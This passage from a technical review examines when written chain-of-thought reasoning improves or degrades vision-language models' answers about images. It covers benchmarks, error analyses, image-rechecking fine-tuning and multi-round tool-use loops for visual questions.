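Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *VisRes Bench*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark uses real photographs and has three levels, with four options for each question, so guessing gives 25%:

- **Level 1** hides part of a photograph, and the model has to pick the piece or the complete scene that fits.
- **Level 2** shows a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with one missing. A rule governs the colour, number or orientation of the objects in each row, for example that all three pictures show the same number of objects.
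- **Level 3** combines rules for several of these properties.

They ran three open models with thinking mode off and on, and GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, thinking off → on | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking off → on | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
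| Qwen3-VL-30B, thinking off → on | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |
| GPT-5, low → high effort | 31.4 → 32.6 | 47.0 → 49.8 | 32.9 → 34.4 |

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that thinking helps consistently. It raised the score in every case except MiMo-VL at Level 3, but by widely varying amounts. The open models gained 12 to 19 points at Level 2 but only 5 to 8 at Level 1, where they stayed close to chance while people averaged about 90%.

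The open models also had almost no room to get worse, since without step-by-step reasoning they scored about as well as guessing would. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored nearly 73% on BlindTest without it, so reasoning could lower its score much more.

Written reasoning mainly helps a model calculate, compare or apply a rule after it has read the image. It helps less with reading the image, which means getting the relevant objects, positions and relations right. Separating these two sources of difficulty resolves most of the disagreement about when step-by-step reasoning helps.

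Nearly all the difficulty of BlindTest lies in reading the image. Once a model has seen whether two circles overlap, it needs no further reasoning to answer. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues confirmed that the closeness of the shapes was the problem by moving them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in counting overlapping circles then rose from 66% to 100%, although the counting was the same.

In the Level 2 grids, both parts matter. The model has to read several pictures, find the rule and apply it to the options. How much it can gain depends on whether it reads the pictures well enough to start. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 about single pictures from the grids, and the results track its scores on whole grids that follow the same simple rule:

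| Property of the objects | GPT-5 reading one picture | GPT-5 on grids where each row shares this property |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 97.6% | 96% |
| Number | 94.2% | 61% |
| Orientation | 49.6% | 22% |

The rule is the same in all three rows of the table, so failing to find it can't explain the difference. Small reading errors also add up. If a puzzle requires reading all eight visible pictures, a model that reads 94.2% of pictures correctly will get all eight right only about 62% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Reasoning can't recover a number that the model misread unless the model notices the mistake and looks again.

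In another test, Malagurski Törtei and colleagues replaced each picture with a short description such as "3 blue globes", so GPT-5 did not have to read the images. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to 85.0% at Level 2 and from about 34% to 66.0% at Level 3. Enlarging the pictures from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side raised its Level 2 accuracy only from 42.8% to 49.0%. GPT-5 could therefore handle most of the single-property rules, but it often failed to get the facts it needed from the pictures. It still got about a third of the Level 3 puzzles wrong with perfect descriptions, so the reasoning in those puzzles was also hard.

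The boundary between reading an image and working out the answer isn't always sharp. In the classification by Jin and colleagues, a model can identify every number in a puzzle correctly and still miss which ones belong together. Recognizing that two triangles are similar could count as either reading or working. For such steps, a written rationale helps only if the model can describe the relation correctly.

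An average can also hide gains and losses of this kind. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes in 12 open models. Thinking improved accuracy by almost 14 points on two tasks and reduced it by 8.9 and 7.4 points on two others, but the average change across all tasks was only +0.9 points. The default limit of 1,024 tokens was fairly low, so the result may not apply to much longer reasoning.

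*The Perceptual Observatory* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of thinking depended on the condition of the image. One of its tasks gives a model a face with boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and asks it to draw the matching boxes on an altered version of that face. Among the small open models tested, thinking improved results on clean images and on images with ordinary changes such as blur. On faces that an image generator had heavily restyled, models kept less of their accuracy with thinking than without it.

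### Newer models at different levels of effort

The cleanest test is to vary only how much one model reasons. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with the strongest models available in November 2026. Their benchmark contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. They chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models answered without tools.

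The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, so one wrong answer among the 16 counts as a failure. Occasional mistakes therefore lower this score much more than they lower ordinary accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered correctly 97.8% of the time, but its strict score was 92.4%.

Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On vision questions, which involve counting, colours, arrows, charts and text in images, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with vision, averaged over all 18 models in their main comparison.

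Most of the mathematical and algorithmic questions contain no image, however, so the comparison reflects the difference between text and images more than differences between kinds of visual question. The effect also varied between models. Reducing effort from the highest setting to low lowered the overall benchmark scores of GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon by 18 to 20 points, but lowered GPT-6 Astra's by only 2.5. For Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

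Kelly and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers, and another model broadly confirmed its labels. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). By contrast, on a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, where models did best.

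Extra reasoning can achieve little on harder visual tasks when a model misreads the image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a set of 85 items in 17 tasks that require repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope to list the labels along it or counting the patches of cloth with a given shape. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at its highest effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per item. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not make it more accurate.

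The models usually went wrong early. In path-following tasks, most answers were wrong after one or two steps, and no run got a whole path right. In counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the scenes became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to get the right evidence from the image, not that they ran out of reasoning steps. With 85 items, a rise from 2.4% to 10.6% means seven more correct answers.

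Longer reasoning did help on some visual questions with many dependent steps. *PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on video questions that combine several conditions, such as who a person is, when something happens and how two events are related. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate as its reasoning limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

The effect was much larger on the maze images in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026). GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium effort. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same settings, including all 16 in the hardest group at medium effort. Mazes suit written reasoning because a model can turn the picture into a grid and then carry out breadth-first search (BFS) in text, exploring every route one step at a time.

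ActiveVision also contains mazes, but they look like photographs, with hedges and shadows instead of clean walls. GPT-5.5 solved none of the five, even at its highest effort. Five mazes are too few for a precise estimate, and the two sets differ in more than appearance. But the contrast fits the idea that the model could search for a path but couldn't make out the hedges.

The Claude models in *From Pixels to BFS* solved only 2 to 6 mazes at any reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet fell from 6 to 2 with low-effort reasoning turned on. If these models misread the walls, more reasoning would not have helped, because they would have been searching the wrong maze.

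## Why can written reasoning make a visual answer worse?

A model can answer a question about a picture correctly when it responds immediately and then get it wrong after reasoning about it. Misreading the picture does not explain this change. Researchers have proposed that putting an image into words may lose visual detail, that the answer may follow a false sentence in the rationale, that attention to the image may fade as the text grows, or that the rationale may never reach an answer. These explanations can all be true, since they mostly concern different questions and rationales of different lengths.

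### Words that lose visual detail

Putting what they saw into words can make people worse at recognizing it. For example, people who describe a face sometimes find it harder to pick that face out of a lineup, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings like this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to predict where CoT prompting would lower a model's accuracy.

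They adapted the face experiment for vision-language models. Each of their 500 problems showed one face and then five candidates, one of which was a second picture of the same person. An image generator made all the faces in a problem from the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair. Written reasoning about those traits would therefore fit every candidate equally well, so the model had to compare details that are hard to name. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

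| Model | Direct answering | CoT prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse with the CoT prompt, although the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B could be due to chance. The two InternVL2 models scored worse than random guessing because weak models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Accuracy also fell when Liu and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether two pictures showed the same person, so losing track of the order of the images does not fully explain the drop.

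Liu and colleagues tested models on six tasks in which thinking in words harms people, and CoT prompting consistently harmed the models in only three. One of the other three, also visual, shows two cups of different shapes and asks how much water one of them needs so that the water in both reaches the rim at the same tilt. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models scored 35% to 42% with direct answering and 31% to 40% with CoT prompting, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words did not replace a better method.

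The size of the effect in people also depends on timing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a large replication of the face experiment. In 31 laboratories, describing a face straight after seeing it lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 points in the original experiments. When people waited 20 minutes before describing the face, as in one of the originals, 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 points.

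People in these experiments compare the lineup with their memory of a face, which describing the face can distort. A model still has the image tokens of the first face in its context when it chooses. Verbal overshadowing therefore helps predict which tasks written reasoning might make worse, but it can't explain why a model would choose the wrong face when the picture is still available.

### Answers that follow the text

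Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, looked for the point in the rationale where the answer goes wrong. The study tested 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and six closed models, using two-option questions about depth or position, such as whether one shape is in front of another.

Zhang tested what a model would answer at a given point by stopping it there, adding the text "Answer: (" and recording which option letter had the higher probability. This procedure, called a forced readout, gives the direct answer when used straight after the question and the CoT answer when used after a rationale. Repeating it after each sentence shows where the answer changes.

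On 2,850 questions, rationales of at most a few hundred words significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. They raised one model's accuracy by 2.5 points. Much of the loss came from Synthetic Depth, a set of computer-drawn scenes. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

Zhang then tested whether the extra text alone lowered accuracy. When neutral filler of the same length replaced the rationale and the answer was requested in a new turn, every model stayed within 2.3 points of its accuracy when answering directly. Accuracy recovered by at most 0.8 points when the image was shown again after the rationale. The rationale's content therefore mattered much more than its length.

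#### How a false sentence gets written

In a picture of overlapping shapes, the overlap is a reliable cue to depth, while vertical position and size can mislead. Many open models treated the lower shape as the closer one when they answered directly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so on 96% of the questions in a set where the lower shape was closer only half the time.

Writing a rationale made all 13 open models that Zhang tested for this shortcut rely on it less. That helped some models that the shortcut had misled, but it could also reduce the use of helpful cues. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96.3% when it answered directly, relying on the overlap, and writing a rationale lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points. In Synthetic Depth, the front shape is always the larger one, so a model can answer from size alone. Writing a rationale lowered accuracy on this task by 8.4 to 25.8 points for five of the seven models that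 Zhang studied most closely, all with up to 8 billion parameters.

On questions that a model answered correctly without a rationale but incorrectly with one, the forced readout usually favoured the correct option until a single sentence reversed it permanently. Most of these sentences stated a spatial relation. Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra compare them with the images. In Synthetic Depth, 88.0% of the sentences they could judge contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of sentences at similar positions in rationales that led to correct answers.

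The models often held the correct information internally even when they wrote the opposite. Zhang trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations at the word that states the relation, and it recovered the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy in three models. This shows that the information was present, but not that the model could use it. Accuracy did not improve when Zhang pushed the activations in the direction the classifier had found.

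#### How the sentence replaces the picture

Zhang tested whether a picture that contradicts the rationale still affects the answer. Agreement between the rationale and the answer is not itself a flaw, because a model that reasons well should follow its own reasoning.

The test used 200 scenes of two overlapping shapes. Each scene had a twin in which the shapes had swapped places, so that the one in front was now behind and the right answer flipped. Zhang measured how strongly the answer depended on the picture as

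image effect = P(a | original image) − P(a | twin image)

Here a is the right answer for the original image, and P is the probability, in percent, that the model gives it. A model that always follows the picture scores 100, and one that ignores it scores 0.

When the seven models answered directly, the image effect ranged from 3.0 to 76.5 points. The models at the low end could hardly read the overlap. Zhang then gave each model its own earlier rationale, with the concluding sentence removed, and showed it either the original or the twin. The image effect fell to between 2.0 and 8.9 points. It dropped from 76.5 to 8.9 in Molmo-7B-D and from 62.3 to 8.4 in Qwen3-VL-8B, the two models that had read the overlap best.

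The image effect also fell in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, from 92.8 points to 0.1. Some of its rationales still contained a conclusion after the first round of trimming. Removing conclusions more strictly raised the effect to 24.2 points, still far below 92.8.

The same thing happened with photographs. Zhang mirrored 151 photos that had questions about left and right, which reverses the correct answer. The average image effect was 69.6 points when the model answered directly and 3.4 when its own rationale was held fixed. In 125 cases, the rationale had stated a false relation about the original photo, and the picture never led the model to correct it.

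A true statement influenced the answers as much as a false one. When Zhang replaced the first statement about the two shapes with the correct relation and let each model continue, five of six models exceeded their direct-answer accuracy by 14.3 to 34.9 points. The exception, Molmo-7B-D, fell 12.3 points below its direct-answer accuracy because of how it draws conclusions.

Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models conflicting images and text. The models relied more on whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted less than an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

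Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked models whether a named object appears in a photograph. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, uncertainty about the answer word predicted invented objects well, scoring 0.899 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the Thinking version of the same model, it scored 0.492. The written reasoning had apparently settled the answer before the model gave it, so uncertainty about the answer word no longer helped detect errors. This depended on the model, since the score was 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also writes out its reasoning.

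#### How a true sentence can still lead to a wrong answer

A model can also write a true relation and then pick the wrong option. This happened mostly when the question reversed the wording. For example, a model might write that F is in front of K and then answer no to "Is K behind F?" After writing a true relation, models got 29.5% of reversed questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that repeated the relation in the same form. Even when Zhang inserted the true sentence, Molmo-7B-D got only 17.1% of reversed questions right, compared with 99.0% of those that repeated the relation.

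Zhang sorted 3,014 cases in which one of the seven models was right directly and wrong with a rationale:

| How the rationale ended, before its conclusion | Share of the 3,014 losses |
|---|---|
| A false spatial relation | 57% |
| A true relation, followed by the wrong option | 24% |
| No clear relation | 20% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and they differ greatly between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 96% of the losses ended in a false relation, while in Molmo-7B-D, 61% had a true relation followed by the wrong option. Rationales also corrected 2,502 wrong direct answers from the same models, and three quarters of those cases ended in a true relation.

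The false relations resemble the magnet mistake in Multimodal-CoT, though that model never received the picture, while Zhang's models had it in their context throughout.

#### When writing helps and when it hurts

If the answer follows the written relation, the effect of the rationale depends mainly on how accurate that relation is. On questions where the rationale states a relation, Zhang writes the gain from CoT prompting as

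gain = (W − D) + A

W is the accuracy of the last relation in the rationale, D is the accuracy of direct answering on the same questions, and A accounts for answers that don't match the written relation. On questions about depth in ordinary photographs, A was close to zero, so W − D alone predicted the gain with an average error of 1.3 points. The written relation was less accurate than the direct answer in 11 of 13 combinations of model and benchmark.

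The formula also covers models that benefit from reasoning. MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, two open reasoning models, wrote relations that were more accurate than their direct answers. On the set where height and size are unreliable, reasoning improved their accuracy by 5.7 and 8.2 points, respectively.

No one can use the formula to decide in advance whether to ask for a rationale, because W is known only after someone has graded the written relations. But it helps explain why the average effect on a benchmark can look small. On 767 questions about photographs, CoT prompting changed the seven models' accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Yet it lowered accuracy by several points when the task was to judge which of two marked points is closer, and raised it by 8.6 points when the task was to judge which object is higher.

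### Attention that fades in long rationales

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three open reasoning models partway through their reasoning, at commas, full stops or line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer each time. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, levelled off and then began to fall. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on what is in the picture, it ended more than 2% below its peak, which wiped out nearly all the benefit of reasoning.

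GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers from one of the models, Vision-R1. About 55% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were logic errors. For most of the perception errors, the model would have given the right answer if it had stopped reasoning at some earlier point. Tian and colleagues point out that this is a loose measure. A question counts if any of several early answers is right, so lucky guesses raise the figure.

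One explanation for the decline is visual forgetting, in which a model relies less on the image as its rationale grows. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to the image being given only once, at the start, which makes it harder to reuse as more text follows. In an example that Tian and colleagues plotted, the share of attention on the image tokens fell to almost nothing by the end. Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the text that reasoning models wrote, with the models reconsidering the image less often as they went on.

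Tian and colleagues tested the explanation by reinserting the image at four points along the rationale. Accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less.

This seems to conflict with Zhang's experiment, in which showing the image again recovered almost nothing. Both results can hold because the experiments differed in two ways. Zhang limited prompted rationales to 512 tokens, so the image had less text to compete with. Zhang also showed the image again only after the rationale was complete, when any false relation was already written and only the answer remained. Tian and colleagues inserted it during the reasoning, so it could affect the sentences that came next.

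Falling attention to the image is weak evidence of harm on its own. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found, in several models on four benchmarks, that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The decline therefore starts well within the length of Zhang's short rationales, where showing the image again made almost no difference. The 1.5% gain from showing it again in longer rationales is better evidence that models forget the image, although the effect is small.

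Some researchers have tried to fix this through training. Tian and colleagues added checkpoints to the rationale where the model had to judge whether simple statements about the image were true, and rewarded it for judging correctly. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 2% to 4% higher on average than strong comparison models. *Remember-R1* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, and directly rewards the use of visual evidence during reasoning. Gains like these suggest that keeping track of the image helps, but the rewards could also improve a model by teaching it to see better.

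### Rationales that never reach an answer

Small models can also fail simply because they don't finish their reasoning, and an unfinished rationale counts as a wrong answer. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on MathVision, a set of 3,040 mathematics problems with pictures. These models still write a short solution with thinking off, so the test compares long reasoning with short reasoning, not with direct answering.

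| Qwen3.5 model | Rationales that finish | Accuracy when they finish | Accuracy with thinking on | Accuracy with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 46.1% | 30.4% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 2 billion | 64.5% | 62.2% | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| 4 billion | about 90% | 76.3% | 68.3% | 65.9% |

With thinking on, the two smaller models did slightly worse overall, even though the rationales they finished were fairly accurate for models of that size. The problems with finished rationales were probably easier, so the third column overstates how accurate thinking would be on the whole set. More than a third of the 2-billion-parameter model's rationales produced no answer. Most of these hit the 32,768-token limit, and a few got stuck repeating the same text.

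Raising the limit to 80,000 tokens let most of the unfinished rationales reach an answer, but fewer than a quarter of those answers were right.

Tan and colleagues found that models left more rationales unfinished when the information was in the picture instead of the text. They used 788 problems from MathVerse, each of which comes in several versions with the same mathematics but more or less of the information in the diagram. The 2-billion-parameter model left 3.9% of its rationales unfinished when all the information was in text and 13.6% when it was all in the picture. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.6% to 2.2%. In the unfinished rationales, the models kept returning to ambiguous details, such as a crowded label or a small right-angle mark. Going back over the same image tokens gave them no sharper view, so they kept rechecking what they had already read.

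Tan and colleagues propose a method called YOTO, in which the model first writes up to four short solutions. If these don't settle the question, the model gets one attempt at long reasoning. A small classifier monitors the model's internal state and stops the attempt if it looks likely to fail, and the model then returns to short solutions. On MathVision, YOTO raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 40.1% to 57.3% and the 4-billion model's from 68.3% to 73.7%, above the 72.8% that the 9-billion model scored with thinking on.

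Much of that gain comes from making several attempts. Taking the most common answer from eight short solutions, without long reasoning, scored 54.5% with the 2-billion-parameter model and 71.3% with the 4-billion-parameter one. YOTO also generated more than twice as many tokens per problem as ordinary thinking.

Thinking can still improve a model's score when many of its rationales are unfinished. On MathVision, InternVL3.5-2B left 31% of its rationales unfinished but still scored 36.5% with thinking on, compared with 24.2% with it off.

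A model can also fail to give a clear answer after short reasoning. On Singal's 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave no clear answer to 22%. It scored 71.0% overall and 91.1% on the questions it did answer, while the Instruct version scored 87.4% overall. Most of the undecided cases had a rationale, averaging only 124 tokens. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking left about 1% undecided, so the problem probably comes from how a model was trained. When answers are missing, a reported loss from reasoning can depend on how the evaluation treats them.

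### Do the strongest models have the same weakness?

Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Zhang also tested six closed models, and writing a rationale did not make any of them worse. On the basic twin scenes, five of the six scored 99% or more with or without one. To make mistakes more likely, Zhang built a harder set of 576 questions with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and distracting shapes. Accuracy ranged from 60.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 96.7% for Gemini 4 Argon. A written rationale did not significantly reduce any model's ability to tell which shape was in front, and it slightly improved GPT-6 Astra's.

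This comparison is less clean than the one for open models because the closed models, by default, often reason in text that the user does not see, even when asked for only an answer. It therefore partly compares hidden reasoning alone with hidden reasoning plus a visible rationale.

Zhang's test with swapped images is more informative. Zhang gave each model its own earlier rationale, with the conclusion removed, as its previous reply. A new message then included either the original image or its twin and requested only the option letter, with reasoning set as low as the service allowed. The table gives the image effect on 150 of the harder questions.

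| Model | Image effect, answering directly | Image effect, own rationale held fixed | Reasoning before the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | nearly always |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | always |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 | off |
| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 | mostly off |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 | off |

The first three models followed the new picture even though their own text contradicted it. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes pointed out the correction in its reply. The other three, like the open models, stuck to what they had written. The gap was as clear on an easier set, where the image effect was 100 points for the first three and between 4.7 and 12.8 for the others.

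The models that ignored the picture were the ones with reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from that setting rather than the models. The evidence from GPT-6 Astra is mixed. On five pairs of harder questions, it did not reason before answering and gave the same answer to both images in each pair. It also skipped reasoning on 59 pairs from the easier set, but there its answers followed the picture every time. Because the model chose when to skip reasoning, probably on questions it found easy, neither result shows whether the setting caused the difference.

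Looking again also did not correct initial mistakes. On 17 of the harder questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had written a false relation about the original image. Its image effect on these was −52.9 points, meaning it tended to give the wrong answer for both pictures. It had probably misread the overlap the same way each time.

### Teaching a model to check again

Zhang first tried to fix the open models without training them. One method had the model record, in a fixed format, the objects, their positions and which was in front. Another had it rewrite any sentence that turned the forced readout against its direct answer. The second method recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points in the cases where a rationale had done significant harm, but it also lost most of the corrections that rationales had made to wrong direct answers. It never significantly beat direct answering, and none of the methods did better than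 direct answering on average.

A small fine-tuning experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B was more successful. Zhang used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Each training example contained a computer-drawn scene and one of the model's own rationales with the conclusion removed. The right answer always matched the picture, regardless of the rationale, and Zhang scored only the answer letter during training.

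One version of the training paired half the rationales with pictures that contradicted them. The other kept each rationale with its own picture, but 13.3% of its examples still had a conflict because the original model had written something false.

Both versions learned to check the picture, and they did so on photographs even though they were trained only on drawn scenes. With the model's original rationale held fixed, the image effect on mirrored photos rose from 1.3 points to 90.7 for the version trained on rationales that kept their own pictures, and to 93.4 for the version trained with half the rationales contradicted. On photographed objects pasted over one another, it rose from 2.9 points to 51.7 and 58.9, respectively. On the 2,850 questions where CoT prompting had lowered the original model's score by 3.0 points, the loss almost disappeared.

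Training on deliberate contradictions had the side effect of making the model rely less on its text. When Zhang replaced the mirrored photos with plain grey images, leaving the rationale as the only evidence, the model trained on its own pictures still followed the rationale 95.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the model trained on contradictions. The model trained on its own pictures also kept more of the answers that the original model had gotten right both with and without a rationale. With the original rationales, it answered 96.2% of those questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the model trained on contradictions and 98.9% before training.

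The experiment tests one model on two-option questions about position, where the answer usually depends on a single sentence. A count or a chart reading may depend on a dozen statements, each of which the model would have to check against the picture.

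## How does a model answer over several rounds of tool use?

Multi-round tool use lets a model bring in new information while it reasons. Without tools, even a model that checks its text against the picture has only the image tokens it received at the start.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. The context starts with the image, the question and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by either an answer or a tool call.
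3. If it has written an answer, the loop ends.
4. If it has written a call, a program outside the model runs the tool and adds the observation to the context.
5. The loop returns to step 2, unless the model has reached a limit on the number of calls or the length of the context.

Let r_i be the reasoning in round i, T_i the tool call, O_i the observation, and h_i everything the model has written and received in earlier rounds. Then

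(r_i, T_i) = M(I, p_t, q, h_i)

O_i = tool(T_i)

h_{i+1} = h_i followed by r_i, T_i and O_i

The prompt p_t describes the tools. In the last round, the model writes the answer a instead of a call. The formula for CoT prompting was

(r, a) = M(I, p_c, q)

The loop differs from CoT prompting mainly in the observation O_i, which gives the model new input between stretches of reasoning. With CoT prompting, the model itself writes everything between the question and the answer. If the model answers in its first round, it receives no observation and the loop reduces to a single reasoning pass.

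Each r_i is usually itself a chain of thought, in which the model works out what it still needs to know or what the last observation means. Tool use therefore adds to written reasoning instead of replacing it, and the model can write a false sentence in any round.

A tool call is text in a fixed format that a program can read. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose only tool is a zoom. Each call gives the corners of a box, as fractions of the image's width and height, and names the image to crop, which can be the original or a crop returned by any earlier call. The encoder then turns the new crop into image tokens, as it did with the original.

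### What tools return

Su and colleagues, in their survey of thinking with images, divide visual tools into three groups by what they contribute to the reasoning. Tools that calculate form a useful fourth group:

| What comes back | Examples |
|---|---|
| Text about the image | A caption, or the words that a text-recognition program has found |
| A finer view | A crop, an enlargement, a rotated copy or one frame of a video |
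| A drawn aid | An extra line in a geometry diagram, a highlighted region, or a mask over irrelevant parts |
| A computed value | A distance in pixels, a count or the result of a calculation |

A tool can fit more than one group. In one method the survey describes, a segmentation model divides a picture into regions and puts a symbol on each. The marked picture helps GPT-4V refer to exact places in its answer, so it serves as both a closer analysis of the image and a drawn aid.

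Systems also differ in how much freedom they give the model. Some offer a fixed set of tools, and the model only fills in details such as the corners of a box. Others let it write code. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write code that crops and resizes images, measures and calculates, or draws boxes and lines. A single program can combine several of these operations. The code runs in a separate environment, and the model receives the result for the next round.

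Su and colleagues also describe models that generate a new picture as a step in their reasoning. No outside program is involved, so the picture does not count as an observation in the tool-use loop.

### A chart question in three rounds

Suppose someone photographs a report page with a bar chart that has no numbers on its bars, and asks by what percentage exports grew between 2019 and 2023. The photograph measures 2,400 × 3,200 pixels, and the system shrinks it to 960 × 1,280 before encoding it. If each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels, the page takes up 1,200 tokens. The chart measures 960 × 960 pixels in the original photograph, so only 144 of those tokens cover it.

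In round 1, the model reasons that it needs the axis labels and the heights of two bars, so it calls a tool to crop the chart. The tool cuts the region out of the original photograph and returns it at full size. The crop takes up 900 image tokens. The model can now read the years under the bars and the gridline values, 0 and 50.

In the second round, the model writes a short program to measure the bars. The program scans down the middle of each bar to find the pixel row where the colour changes, and it also finds the two gridlines. It returns row 900 for the 0 line, row 400 for the 50 line, row 580 for the top of the 2019 bar and row 420 for the top of the 2023 bar. The model then reasons that 500 rows stand for 50 units, so one unit is 10 rows. The bars are 320 and 480 rows high, which gives 32 and 48 units, a rise of 50%.

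**Round 3.** The model checks its measurement, because the program might have measured the wrong bar or mistaken a label for the top of one. It draws red lines across the crop at rows 580 and 420 and asks to see the result. The lines touch the tops of the correct bars, so the model answers 50%. If a line had cut through a bar, the model could have corrected the program and measured again.

The model could not have planned the whole sequence in advance, because the program in round 2 depended on what the crop showed. The context grew with each round. The table assumes plausible lengths for the text:

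| Stage | Text tokens added | Image tokens added | Total in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: question, tools and page | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Round 1: reasoning, call and crop | 150 | 900 | 2,550 |
| Round 2: reasoning, program and numbers | 400 | 0 | 2,950 |
| Round 3: reasoning, program and marked crop | 200 | 900 | 4,050 |
| Final reasoning and answer | 100 | 0 | 4,150 |

This basic loop removes nothing from the context, so long searches over large images quickly require a lot of compute. Misleading observations also stay in the context. Su and colleagues give the example of a model that is trying to identify a product's material but zooms in on the wooden table underneath it. The model may then write a sensible analysis of wood grain and varnish that has nothing to do with the question.

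### How the loop developed

Early systems planned every step before any tool ran. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) gave GPT-3 a few instructions paired with short handwritten programs, followed by a new instruction. GPT-3 wrote a program for the new instruction without seeing the image, and an interpreter ran the program line by line. Their system, VisProg, had 20 modules, including an object finder, cropping functions and a small question-answering model. To decide whether a truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, the program finds the people, crops the area on one side of them and checks whether the truck is there.

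Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, used ordinary Python instead of a special set of instructions. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, received a description of the available functions and wrote a program for each question. When the question was how many muffins each child could have for the split to be fair, the program found eight muffins and two children and divided one number by the other. Surís and colleagues write the method as

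z = π(q)

r = φ(x, z)

Here π is the model that turns the question q into a program z, and φ runs the program on the image x to produce the result r. The first formula does not contain x, so the program cannot depend on the image. A program could include conditions, such as what to do if a drink contains alcohol, but Codex never revised the program after seeing a result.

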